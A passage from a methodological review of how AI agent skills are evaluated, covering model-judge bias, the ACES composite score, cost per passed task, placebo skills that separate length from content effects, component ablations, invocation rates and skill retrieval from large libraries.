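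That study also used only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the models tested. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest lift of the 19 combinations, at 22.1 points. This could easily be a coincidence, and the researchers say that the judge generally agreed with their spot checks. Still, regrading a sample of the runs with another company's model would have been a useful test. Kevin and colleagues haven't measured how well judges agree with each other, or with people, on their live runs. Testers can reduce these problems by withholding the logs from the judge and having people grade some of the outputs.

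Checks on the trajectory can find problems that don't appear in the final output. Kevin and colleagues tried a public skill for removing secrets from agent transcripts. Its script left a fake access key in an intermediate file, and the agent cleaned up only the final file. Both measures of the result gave a perfect score with and without the skill. A check of the intermediate file found the key, but only in the run with the skill. This was a single pair of runs, so it shows that such a leak can happen but not how often.

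*AgentLens* (2026) studies "lucky passes" in programming, where an agent passes despite a poor process. The number of tokens used in these passes differed by a factor of 40 between categories, which a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show.

If a trajectory check lists the steps of one workflow, an agent that does good work in an unexpected way loses points. *MedSkill-E²* avoids this by scoring only the final result. It separately records whether the agent opened the skill, so a tester can see both whether the skill helped and whether the agent used it.

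### What the ACES score counts

ACES combines its six measures into one composite score by taking their unweighted average. Across 947 pairs, covering 58 skills and four harnesses, the composite rose by 0.2134, from 0.533 to 0.746. It rose in 689 pairs, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87.

| Measure | What earns points | Lift | Share of composite lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill execution | Opening the expected SKILL.md, running its script, reading before acting, recovering from errors | 0.3263 | 25% |
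| Behavior check | Showing the behaviors on the author's list, according to a model judge | 0.2983 | 23% |
| Skill efficiency | Reading only permitted skills, making productive tool calls | 0.2758 | 22% |
| Goal accuracy | Achieving the user's goal, according to a model judge | 0.2167 | 17% |
| Accuracy | Five yes-or-no questions about the answer, put to a model judge | 0.1431 | 11% |
| Security | Avoiding unsafe commands, leaked secrets and forbidden files | about 0.02 | 2% |

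Kevin and colleagues don't state the lift for security, but it can be calculated from the other numbers by subtraction. Skill execution, the behavior check and skill efficiency together account for 70% of the composite lift, and all three give some credit for using the skill.

ACES applies the same checks to the baseline, so an agent without the skill loses the points for opening SKILL.md and running its script. It can still get credit for recovering from errors and not wasting tool calls. Whether it can pass the behavior check depends on which behaviors the author lists. A baseline agent can ask before deleting a file, but it can't satisfy "read git-skill/SKILL.md before executing", an example from Kevin and colleagues. They acknowledge that the baseline may be unable to satisfy skill execution and the behavior check, so they also report an outcome-only lift of 0.1799, averaged over accuracy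 and goal accuracy.

In *Evaluating AI Agent Skill Performance with NVIDIA SkillEvaluator*, a blog post about the public version of the system, NVIDIA (2026) says that the efficiency score has the same problem, because it includes points for using the skill correctly.

Suppose an agent opens a useless skill, reads it, and does what it would have done anyway. It passes two of the four skill-execution checks that the baseline must fail: opening the file, and reading before acting. This raises its skill-execution score by 0.5 and the composite by 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08. According to NVIDIA's *Reports & Results*, a page of the software's documentation, a lift of 0.05 or more means that a skill "measurably helps". If the software scores runs as the paper describes, a useless skill can reach that threshold just because the agent reads it.

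The outcome-only lift is much better, but it has a smaller version of the same problem. One of the five accuracy questions asks whether the agent identified the correct skill. If the baseline always failed that question and the runs with skills always passed it, that alone would add 0.2 to the accuracy lift, more than the 0.1431 that Kevin and colleagues found. The question's actual effect is probably smaller, but they don't report scores for each question. Goal accuracy has no such question, so it's the best measure here of whether the skills helped. It rose from 0.472 to 0.689, a large improvement. However, it still depends on a model judge that reads the whole conversation.

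The composite helps show what went wrong with a skill. If skill execution rises and goal accuracy doesn't, the agent is finding the skill and following it, but the advice isn't helping. The composite can't show how much the skill improves the work, and its 0.2134 isn't comparable with the 16.6 pp in *SkillsBench*. Some behaviors matter in themselves, such as asking before deleting files. An author can report these as a separate outcome, leaving out any that a baseline agent couldn't show.

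Missing scores are another concern, because the 947 pairs include only those with a score on both sides. When Kevin and colleagues went back to the raw records, they found 40 cases with a baseline score but no score for the run with the skill. They recalculated the lift with those 40 counted as failures. The composite lift fell from 0.215 to 0.184 and the goal-accuracy lift from 0.218 to 0.190, so the skills still helped. (The starting figures differ slightly from the main results because the researchers could reconstruct only 898 of the pairs.)

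The blog post reports larger gains from more than 300 skills for NVIDIA's own products. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose from 46 to 87 for correctness and from 39 to 78 for effectiveness. NVIDIA treats both as fair comparisons with the baseline, but effectiveness includes following the expected workflow, which Kevin and colleagues measure with the behavior check. NVIDIA had also put the skills through its evaluation before publishing them, so they may be better than average. For 85% of the skills, NVIDIA ran each task only once per condition.

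### Tokens, money and time

A skill can be worth having because it makes the agent cheaper or faster, and a skill that raises the pass rate may not be worth its cost. One way to combine the two is the cost per pass, which is the average cost of a run divided by the pass rate. Here it is for three of the agents in *SkillsBench*, using the costs and pass rates that Li and colleagues report:

| Agent | Cost per run, without → with skills | Pass rate, without → with skills | Cost per pass, without → with skills |
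|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | $10.99 → $6.37 | 42.1% → 53.1% | $26.10 → $12.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | $5.21 → $6.74 | 43.0% → 61.2% | $12.12 → $11.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | $0.84 → $1.88 | 33.8% → 52.8% | $2.49 → $3.56 |

In OpenHands, Opus 4.7 performed better and cost less with skills, and its average time per task fell from 10 minutes to 6.5. In Claude Code, skills raised its cost per run but slightly lowered its cost per passed task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more tasks with skills, but its cost per passed task rose. This may still be a good trade if a failed task costs the user much more than a dollar.

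Six of the ten agents with recorded prices in *SkillsBench* cost less per run with skills, but 17 of the 19 combinations in the study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues cost more. A likely reason is that the second study's tasks were easier. A skill can save the agent many failed attempts on a hard task, but it mostly adds text to read on a task the agent would have finished anyway.

An average can hide tasks on which a skill greatly increases token use. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which covers 49 tasks, agents with skills used on average 1.91 times as many tokens as agents without them, but the median was 1.09 times. On one task, the skill raised the score by 14.3 pp and multiplied token use by 22. On another, where the score had no room to improve, token use rose almost sevenfold. Testers should therefore report the median and the worst cases along with the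 mean.

Two runs that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 57% more tokens per run with skills, but the average recorded cost was 18% lower. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) calculates the cost in dollars from all three kinds of token and reports that making skills shorter didn't reduce it.

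Time also needs its own measurement. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a study of skills compiled from agents' past runs, skills reduced the number of tokens per passed task in all eight comparisons, but the model GPT-6 Luna was slower with skills at its low and medium effort settings.

NVIDIA tracks tokens separately from its efficiency score, so a skill with a high efficiency lift doesn't necessarily reduce token use. NVIDIA gives two examples, each from a single attempt. A skill for reducing memory use cut the agent's tokens from 617,306 to 142,540 and more than halved its running time. A skill for installing a piece of software raised tokens from 25,227 to 55,582 and made the agent about 20% slower.

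The evaluation also costs money. NVIDIA's *Tier 3*, a guide to running these comparisons, estimates the number of runs as cases × agents × attempts × 2, because each attempt needs a run with the skill and one without. Twenty cases, two agents and three attempts come to 240 runs. At the prices Li and colleagues recorded for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, those runs would cost about $1,400, excluding any model judge. The guide suggests starting with one agent, one attempt and a small set of cases that the author has checked by hand.

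## Separating a skill's content from the effect of adding text

An agent with a skill has the skill's advice, but it also has more text in its context than the baseline agent. Extra text can change the result whatever it is about. It can distract the model from the request, or a general instruction such as "check the output before finishing" can make the agent more careful on any task.

Suppose the expense skill raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%. The company's cost codes may have caused the gain, but a page of unrelated instructions might have raised the rate as much. Comparing the result only with runs without the skill can't distinguish these explanations. If the score falls, the same comparison can't tell the skill's author whether to correct the advice or shorten it.

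### Adding a placebo

Medical trials handle a similar problem by giving some patients a pill with no active ingredient. The equivalent here is a *placebo skill*, an irrelevant skill of about the same length as the real one. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, a study of web development skills, run each task under three main conditions:

- **C0:** no skill
- **C1:** the skill under test
- **C2:** a placebo skill

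Writing C0, C1 and C2 for the pass rates,

total effect (C1 − C0) = length effect (C2 − C0) + content effect (C1 − C2)

The equation holds for any three numbers because C2 cancels out. The names "length" and "content" fit the two parts only if the placebo affects performance through its length alone. If the placebo does harm for another reason, the length effect will come out too low and the content effect too high by the same amount.

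Unlike a decoy, which stays in the workspace in both conditions, a placebo takes the place of the skill.

The decision to install a skill depends on its total effect, since nobody can load the advice without the text. Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of adding text helps the skill's author decide what to change.

### The web development study

Yang and Fan took 31 public skills and 50 web projects, each a series of 20 tasks that build on one another. They judged every pairing of skill and project by hand and kept the 117 in which the skill covered the project's main technology. Four models attempted each pair three times per condition. The agent gets two tries at each task, and failing both ends the project, so an agent that fails early also misses all the later tasks.

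One study put SKILL.md directly into every prompt and left the skill's other files in the workspace. This fixed the amount of added text, so the researchers could choose a placebo within 5% of the real skill's size in bytes. Each placebo was another skill from the collection that they had judged irrelevant to the project.

The skills lowered the average pass rate for all four models:

| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
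|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 pp | −3.3 pp | −0.9 pp |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 pp | −3.5 pp | +1.2 pp |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 pp | −0.2 pp | −1.1 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 pp | −0.6 pp | −1.4 pp |

For Sonnet, the total effect of −4.2 is the sum of a length effect of −3.3 and a content effect of −0.9, so an irrelevant skill did nearly four-fifths as much damage as the relevant one. The length effects on Sonnet and Qwen are probably not due to chance, but Sonnet's content effect could be. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek had length effects close to zero, and most of their loss came from the skill's content. Yang and Fan call Sonnet and Qwen length-distracted and recommend shorter prompts for them. They call GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek content-misled and recommend reviewing the skill's advice.

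The evidence for distraction is better than the evidence for misleading content. The content effects for Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are nearly the same, between −0.9 and −1.4 pp, so these models differ mainly in how the placebo affects them. GPT-5.1's whole loss could be due to chance. Sonnet's baseline also varied by 4.4 pp among its three rounds of runs, about as much as the largest effect in the table.

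Yang and Fan also looked at the combinations where a skill raised the score, and found that the skill also beat the placebo in 60% to 95% of them, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that most of the gains came from content. But if all three scores varied only by chance around the same average, the skill would still beat the placebo in about two-thirds of these cases (ignoring ties), because selecting the wins favors lucky runs with the skill. Only Qwen's 95% is well above that rate, while the other three models had 60%, 64% and 71%.

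Individual projects show more clearly how a skill's content can matter. One project is a widget that refreshes a page when the user pulls it down. Without a skill, Sonnet scored 0% because it created an empty box, which has no size, and the test required a visible one. The skill explains that page elements need text and an explicit visibility rule. With it, Sonnet got past that task and scored 18%. With the placebo, it still scored 0%, so the whole 18 pp gain came from the skill's content.

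The skill's content did harm in another project, which asked for a form titled "Create Blog". The test searched for that text and failed because it appeared on both the heading and a button. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second try and passed. The skill recommends that button labels restate the operation, so with it Sonnet chose "Create Blog Post", which still contains "Create Blog", and the project ended at task 4. The advice was reasonable, since a person would have no trouble with that button, but the test was very literal. This happened in one run of three, and such cases can't explain most of Sonnet's losses because the average effect of content on its results was small.

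The skills also raised token use by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for DeepSeek. These results give skill authors a good reason not to put whole skills into every prompt. They are weaker evidence about ordinary harnesses, where the agent reads SKILL.md only if it decides to open it.

### Tasks a model knows and tasks it can't know

The web projects used popular frameworks that the models already knew fairly well. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, which presents a library of 216,938 skills, tested both familiar tasks and tasks with rules that no model could know. They compared four conditions, or "arms":

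- **Baseline:** no skill
- **Keyword:** three skills that a search of the library's titles returned for the task
- **Placebo:** three fixed, irrelevant skills of matched length
- **Oracle:** the one skill that the task needs, used only on the unknowable tasks

The familiar tasks were about 2,000 problems in programming and data processing, such as writing database queries. Sha and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on all of them and the other three models on about 500, then left out subject areas in which a model never succeeded. For the other set of tasks, they invented rules, such as custom checksums and number formats, and described each rule only in a skill.

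| Model | Familiar: baseline | Familiar: keyword | Familiar: placebo | Invented rules: baseline → oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% → 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 0% → 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 0% → 99% |

On the familiar tasks, the retrieved skills did no better than the placebo for any model. Haiku, which has the most data with 1,979 tasks, passed 77 fewer with the retrieved skills than with no skills, and 57 fewer with the placebo. The total effect is −3.9 percentage points, of which −2.9 is the length effect and −1.0 the content effect. Sonnet 4 had a similar split in the web study. Most of Haiku's loss also appeared with irrelevant text. Without the placebo, someone might have attributed that loss to bad advice in the library.

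Only relevant content helped with the invented rules. The placebo arm scored 0%. The keyword arm also scored 0%, because the library didn't contain these rules. The oracle arm succeeded on 72% to 100% of the tasks. This is good evidence that models can read and apply an unfamiliar rule, but the size of the gain comes from the experiment's design, as with the accounting connector described earlier. The result doesn't show how often real skills contain something a model lacks.

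Sha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 18 real skills based on research papers. Each task required specific values from a skill, such as the dose of a reagent. The models scored 0% in the first three arms and between 61% and 78% when they received the right skill. The keyword arm failed here because the title search returned other skills, even though the right ones were in the library. The tasks only required the model to find and repeat a value, which is much easier than using a method on new data.

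In all of these experiments, the models answered in a single shot, with the skill text already in the prompt, instead of working as agents with tools. The results are useful evidence about reading and applying a rule, but the sizes of the effects may not be the same for agents. An agent that got distracted might run its code, see the error and recover, or it might keep the extra text in its context for dozens of steps.

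### Taking a skill apart

If a skill has no overall benefit, a useful part may be canceling out a harmful one. A *component ablation* tests this by removing parts of the skill and measuring performance again. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) applied it to four unedited skills written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, statistical analysis and reporting.

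Each skill has a core (when to use it and what steps to follow), worked examples, and reference notes with rules of thumb. Huang deleted sections without rewriting anything else, so the shorter versions differ from the full skill only in what is missing. He tested nine model configurations on 56 tasks, three times per condition, and counted a task as passed if at least two of the three runs passed. The main comparison took 7,560 runs. Another 1,512 runs used a guide to setting up office supplies as a length control. The guide had the same layout as the real skill and a token count within 1% of the skill's.

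The last column covers the 17 medium-difficulty tasks, which the models passed 30% to 80% of the time without a skill. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data.

| Condition | Pass rate, all tasks | Change from no skill, all tasks | Change from no skill, medium tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.3% | | |
| Full skill | 67.5% | −0.8 pp [−3.8, +2.0] | −2.6 pp [−11.1, +5.2] |
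| Core only | 67.5% | −0.8 pp | −5.2 pp [−15.7, +4.6] |
| Core and examples | 68.5% | +0.2 pp | −2.0 pp [−7.8, +3.3] |
| Core and notes | 67.3% | −1.0 pp | −4.6 pp [−12.4, +2.6] |
| Length control | 66.9% | −1.4 pp [−3.4, +0.6] | not reported |

The total effect of −0.8 pp is the sum of a length effect of −1.4 pp and a content effect of +0.6 pp (interval −2.2 to +3.4). All of these could be zero. Huang concludes that the study rules out moderate average effects, but not effects of 1 to 3 pp. The medium tasks had the most room to show a difference, but their intervals are too wide to conclude much from. Of the other tasks, 28 were too easy and 11 too hard to show much change.

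Testing the examples and notes both separately and together also shows whether they interact. Adding the notes lowered the pass rate by 0.2 pp with the core alone and by 1.0 pp with the core and examples. The interaction is the difference, −0.8 pp. This is small, so there is little sign that helpful examples and harmful notes are canceling each other out.

The notes did cause some failures. One task required the model to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The advice in the notes was to copy the previous value for numbers and write "UNKNOWN" for text. The model followed the task and passed when it had only the core, but failed when it also had the notes because it followed them instead.

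The conflicting advice about missing values clearly broke some individual runs, but there is little evidence that it caused the skill's worst result, a fall in data cleaning from 57.1% to 50.8%. The length control, which has no advice about missing values, also lowered data cleaning, to 52.4%. Only 1.6 of the 6.3 pp lost, or two cases out of 126, are therefore a content effect. The version with the core and notes scored 52.4%, the same as the core alone.

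The experiment has no *positive control*, a skill that ought to help, so a reader can't tell whether even a good skill would improve results on these tasks. In Sha and colleagues' study, the oracle arm serves as this control. The experiment's models also answered in a single shot, and its skills were broad guides written by a model, so the results are only weak evidence against expert-written skills.

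Yang and Fan ran an ablation too, but on skills that seemed to work. They chose five combinations of skill and project with gains on at least two of the four models, and removed one section at a time. In this table, a positive number means that the section helped:

| Part of the skill | Contribution, all four models | Contribution, leaving out Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole skill | +5.1 pp [1.0, 9.3] | +6.1 pp [1.6, 10.9] |
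| Rules on what to do | 0.0 pp [−5.1, 4.9] | +4.6 pp [1.1, 8.4] |
| Rules on what to avoid | +3.1 pp [−3.3, 9.8] | +6.1 pp [0.3, 12.9] |
| Example code | −0.7 pp [−5.6, 3.6] | +4.2 pp [2.0, 6.8] |

The examples helped DeepSeek by 8.3 pp and hurt Sonnet by 15.3 pp, so the average effect of nearly zero doesn't reflect either model's result. They also added about 34,000 input tokens per run. Yang and Fan recommend keeping the short rules on what to avoid, which did best in a separate count of individual tasks. This is reasonable advice for saving tokens, but five hand-picked combinations are a weak basis for a general rule about how to write skills.

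The contributions in the last column add up to 14.9 pp, more than twice the effect of the whole skill. This can happen when the sections depend on each other, so that removing any one of them loses much of the same benefit. A section's contribution is therefore the loss from deleting it alone, not its share of the total effect.

Deleting a section also makes the skill shorter, so the effect of removing its content is mixed with the effect of reducing length. Sonnet lost 3.3 pp from irrelevant text in the main experiment, so some of its 15.3 pp gain from losing the examples could be due to length, though the gain is probably too large for length to explain all of it. Replacing the deleted section with irrelevant text of the same length solves this problem, and some methods of dividing credit among components do this.

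Deleting parts of a skill tests whether the agent needs that advice. A tester can also rewrite the skill to test how to present the advice. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrites the same procedures at different levels of abstraction, with and without one worked example.

### What makes a placebo fair

Huang calls his office-supply guide "a control, not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. The effect of added text depends heavily on what the text says. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 96% to 100% of these questions correctly even when 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence surrounded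 the hidden sentence. It scored between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text instead consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the river.

Whitespace was one of the worst fillers, even though it seems like the most neutral. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. A tester could therefore report a length effect of −1.6 or −23.1 percentage points, depending on the filler.

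There is some disagreement about whether length alone does harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that it does, partly because performance fell when the added text was only whitespace. The paper also relies on tests in which filler is hidden from the model but keeps its place in the prompt. Liu found that hiding filler this way lowered scores on the secret-code task by 46 points, while the same filler left visible didn't lower them. Whitespace and hidden text are unusual inputs, so they're poor evidence about ordinary prose. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found little effect when it more than doubled the length of each item with sentences like "The sky is blue." However, Liu's models were very small, and finding a code is much simpler than building a website.

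For skills, this suggests that a placebo's subject matters more than its exact length. Yang and Fan's placebos were other web development skills, so they could contain conventions that clash with the project. Sonnet's 3.3 pp "length effect" may include the effect of such conflicts, in which case its true content effect may be worse than −0.9 pp. A placebo about office supplies is less likely to conflict with code, but it's easier for the model to ignore.

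A placebo can also improve an agent's performance. In live tests by Chettupalli and Dingari, one placebo raised the pass rate, and their procedure for admitting skills accepted it. This can happen when a placebo comes from the same kind of work as the skill and contains good general advice. Testers can still use such a placebo to check whether a skill's specific rules add anything to general advice, but not to isolate the effect of length. Where possible, they should use one placebo from the same field and one or more from unrelated fields, and report each result separately.

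Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, used several controls of this kind on 300 logic problems with 12 models. Besides an irrelevant skill, they tried the correct procedure under another skill's name, and a different procedure under the correct name. Here are the changes in accuracy for four of the models:

| Model | Correct skill | Correct procedure, wrong name | Wrong procedure, correct name | Irrelevant skill |
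|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +52 pp | +50 pp | −1 pp | 0 pp |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +49 pp | +43 pp | +7 pp | +2 pp |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +17 pp | +16 pp | +1 pp | +1 pp |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0 pp | +1 pp | −4 pp | −10 pp |

For the first three models, the gain clearly came from the skill's procedure, not its name. A total effect of zero can be misleading. In the last row, the correct skill appeared to do nothing, but it did 10 points better than an irrelevant one, so its content may have offset the harm from adding any skill. Hu and colleagues matched the irrelevant skill's structure but not its exact length, so the effect of adding one isn't purely due to length. Across all 12 models, that effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5.

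A placebo is harder to use in an ordinary harness. An agent that is cleaning data will read the one-line description of an office-supply skill and leave the file closed, so the placebo adds much less text than the real skill. The web, SkillCenter and data science experiments avoided this by putting the text in the prompt. The tester can do the same in an ordinary harness by forcing both skills to load, but then the test no longer includes the agent's choice of whether to open them. Zhang notes that measuring the effect of the listed descriptions requires another arm, in which the agent can see the description but has no skill to open.

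### What remains open in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* has no control that adds unrelated text of the same length as the skills, so its results can't show how much of the average gain of 16.6 percentage points came from the skills' content and how much from adding text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could reflect "more context", and call for controls with random or irrelevant text. Their runs with skills that the agents wrote themselves only partly substitute for those controls. Scores fell in these runs, so adding procedural text isn't enough by itself to raise them, but Li and colleagues attribute some of the drop to agents that never found the skills and to time spent writing them.

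Extra length probably doesn't explain much of the 16.6 pp gain. In the studies above, irrelevant skills mostly lowered scores or left them unchanged, and the largest gain from one was 5 points, for a single model. If irrelevant skills would also slightly lower scores in *SkillsBench*, the content effect is larger than 16.6 pp. The flood task also suggests that content matters, since irrelevant text wouldn't tell an agent which statistical distribution the Geological Survey uses.

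It's less clear which part of the content helps. The skills combine specialist facts, general working advice and sometimes finished scripts, and the baseline removes all of them at once. A general guide to careful data analysis might produce some of the gain, as might the scripts without the instructions. Testing this would require a placebo from the same field and another arm with the instructions but no scripts.

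The missing control also makes it hard to interpret the results by skill length. Scores rose by 19.0 pp on tasks with compact skills, 21.5 pp on those with standard-length skills, 14.5 pp on those with detailed skills, and 0.7 pp on those with the most comprehensive skills. Li and colleagues recommend focused skills on this basis. But the long skills had different authors and were for different tasks, so harder tasks or worse advice could explain the difference. Padding the compact skills with irrelevant text and rerunning the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from length.

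## Whether the agent finds and uses the skill

The placebo experiments put the skill's text straight into the prompt, but in an ordinary harness the agent decides whether to read past the description. A low lift can therefore mean that the advice is bad or that the agent rarely read it.

### Five steps from the folder to a benefit

For the expense skill to help, it has to be available, and the agent has to notice it, open it and follow it. The advice also has to be useful. Each step can fail separately, and each needs its own measurement:

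| Step | Example of a failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A search of a large library returns other skills | Check which skills the harness listed for the agent |
| Noticed | The description says "helps with finance", and the agent doesn't connect it with receipts | Ask the agent only to choose skills for the request, without doing the task |
| Opened | The agent starts on the spreadsheet without reading SKILL.md | Invocation rate |
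| Followed | The agent reads the cost codes and then invents its own | Check the trajectory and output for the steps the skill requires |
| Useful | The agent follows the skill exactly, but the cost codes are out of date | Lift when the agent has to load the skill |

The *invocation rate* is the share of runs in which the agent opens or uses the available skill. It's easy to measure because opening a file leaves a record in the trajectory. The trajectory shows that the agent noticed a skill only if the agent mentions it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which the model GLM-5 had to program a car's cruise control. It wrote that it would load three skills, but it opened only one of them and failed the task.

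Sometimes an agent does not use the skill. Li and colleagues examined runs in which agents had self-written skills available, and 10 of 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI contained no mention of those skills. The skills' advice therefore had no effect on whether those 10 runs passed or failed.

An agent can open a skill without following it, as *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) also points out. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately on 177 tasks with 79 real skills. They scored only requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without reading the skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs, and in those runs it met 63% of the requirements (weighted by importance). GLM-5.1 opened the skill in only 32% of runs but then met 64%. A clearer skill description could therefore help GLM-5.1 a lot but GPT-5.5 hardly at all. When Han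 and colleagues put the full skill into the agent's initial instructions, it mostly helped models that had often not opened the skill, and barely changed how well agents followed a skill once they had it.

Following part of a skill may be worse than ignoring it. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill and compared each with a run of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 for following the skill completed less of the task than they did without skills, while those that scored above 0.5 completed more. An agent that follows only half of a skill can commit to a file format and never finish producing the file. But an agent that gets stuck for some other reason will also skip steps and fail, so the skill may not cause all of the loss.

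The invocation rate shouldn't always be high, because some tasks don't need the skill. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were on a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure. Among six models, the ones that were best at using skills that applied tended to be worse at leaving unneeded skills closed. To interpret an invocation rate, evaluators therefore need a list of the tasks on which the agent should open the skill.

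### The effect of offering and the effect of using

Suppose the expense skill has a lift of 6 pp, and the agent opens it in 60% of runs. The 6 pp is the effect of *offering* the skill, averaged over all runs, including the 40% in which the agent never opened it.

If merely offering the skill has no other effect, those 40% would have turned out the same without it. They contribute nothing to the lift, so all of it comes from the other 60%. Writing u for the average effect in the runs that used the skill,

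6 pp = 0.6 × u + 0.4 × 0, so u = 6 / 0.6 = 10 pp

In general, the effect of using a skill is the lift divided by the invocation rate. Medical researchers make the same correction when some patients in a trial never take the pill.

An office deciding whether to install the skill should look at the 6 pp, because its agents won't always open the skill either. The skill's author needs both numbers. An effect of 10 pp when the agent opens the skill, compared with 6 pp overall, suggests that the advice is good but the description needs work. The overall effect might not reach 10 pp even if the agent always opened the skill, because the agent may already be opening it on the tasks where it helps most.

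The division is accurate only if the skill has no effect on runs that don't use it, but a description can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never opens the skill. If the description alone lowered performance by 1 pp in every run, reading the skill would have to contribute 7 pp to the average, or 7 / 0.6 = 11.7 pp per run that used it. Dividing also magnifies chance errors in the lift. With an invocation rate of 5%, an error of 1 pp becomes an error of 20 pp in the estimated effect of using the skill.

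### Why users and non-users aren't comparable

A baseline is needed even though the logs already contain runs that opened the skill and runs that didn't. Comparing those two groups can misstate the skill's effect because the agent chose when to open it. If it opens the skill mainly when it is struggling, those runs will have harder tasks and the skill will look worse than it is. The skill will look better than it is if more careful runs are both more likely to open it and more likely to pass anyway.

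*SkillsBench* has examples of both errors. The table covers three models in the OpenHands harness. The last three columns are calculated from the pass rates and invocation counts that Li and colleagues report. A run counts as using a skill if the agent opened at least one of the task's skills.

| Model | Invocation rate | Pass rate, users | Pass rate, non-users | Users minus non-users | Lift ÷ invocation rate |
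|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.9% | 57.3% | 49.5% | 7.8 pp | 35.6 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 68.7% | 34.1% | 34.6 pp | 35.2 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46.4% | 29.8% | 11.7% | 18.1 pp | 8.8 pp |

Comparing Kimi's runs that used the skills with those that didn't suggests a benefit of 7.8 pp, but offering the skills raised its pass rate across all runs by 20.6 pp. If the skills affected only the runs that used them, those runs would have passed about 22% of the time without the skills, compared with 49.5% for the runs that didn't use them. Kimi seems to have left the skills unopened mostly on tasks it could already do.

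Flash Lite shows the reverse. Without the skills, it would have passed about 21% of the cases where it used them and 11.7% of the cases where it didn't, so comparing the two groups makes the skills look twice as helpful as they were. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods nearly agree, but nobody could have known that without the baseline runs.

### From hand-placed skills to a search

*SkillsBench* puts the right skills in the workspace. In April 2026, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested what happens as the agent has to do more of the finding for itself. They collected 34,198 public skills and used 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, with three runs per task in each of six conditions. The table gives pass rates for two of their three models, with the lift in brackets:

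| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% (+20.0 pp) | 41.2% (+20.7 pp) |
| Hand-picked skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2% (+15.8 pp) | 31.6% (+11.1 pp) |
| Hand-picked skills plus distractors, five skills in all | 43.5% (+8.1 pp) | 33.7% (+13.2 pp) |
| Agent searches the collection, with the hand-picked skills in it | 40.1% (+4.7 pp) | 26.7% (+6.2 pp) |
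| Agent searches the collection, without the hand-picked skills | 38.4% (+3.0 pp) | 19.7% (−0.8 pp) |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's lift fell at every step. The largest fall, 7.7 percentage points, came from adding a few distractors while the right skills were still in the workspace. At the same step, the share of runs in which Claude opened all the hand-picked skills dropped from 49% to 31%. Qwen lost most of its lift at other steps. Its small rise with distractors is probably chance, since each condition has only 252 runs.

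The third model, Kimi K2.5, differed in that its remaining failures came after it had opened the skills. It opened a skill in 86% of runs when it could decide for itself, compared with 62% for Claude, and forcing it to load everything made almost no difference (38.5% against 38.9%). Each model ran in a different harness, so the harness, rather than the model, may explain the difference in opening rates.

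When an agent has to search for skills, it can't use one that the search misses. Liu and colleagues measured search performance by *recall*, the share of the hand-picked skills that appear among the results. A single search by meaning, using the task description as the query, found 47% of them in its top five results. Letting Claude try several queries and inspect the results raised recall to 65.5%. With keyword search alone, Claude found only 27%, which fits the failure of title search in the SkillCenter experiments.

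The last step removes the hand-picked skills, so the agent has to adapt more general ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the hand-picked skills fit their tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting. Without such skills, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs. If its lift of 3.0 percentage points came entirely from those runs, the gain in them would have been 18 points. That is hard to believe for skills that fit the tasks poorly, so much of the lift is probably due to chance.

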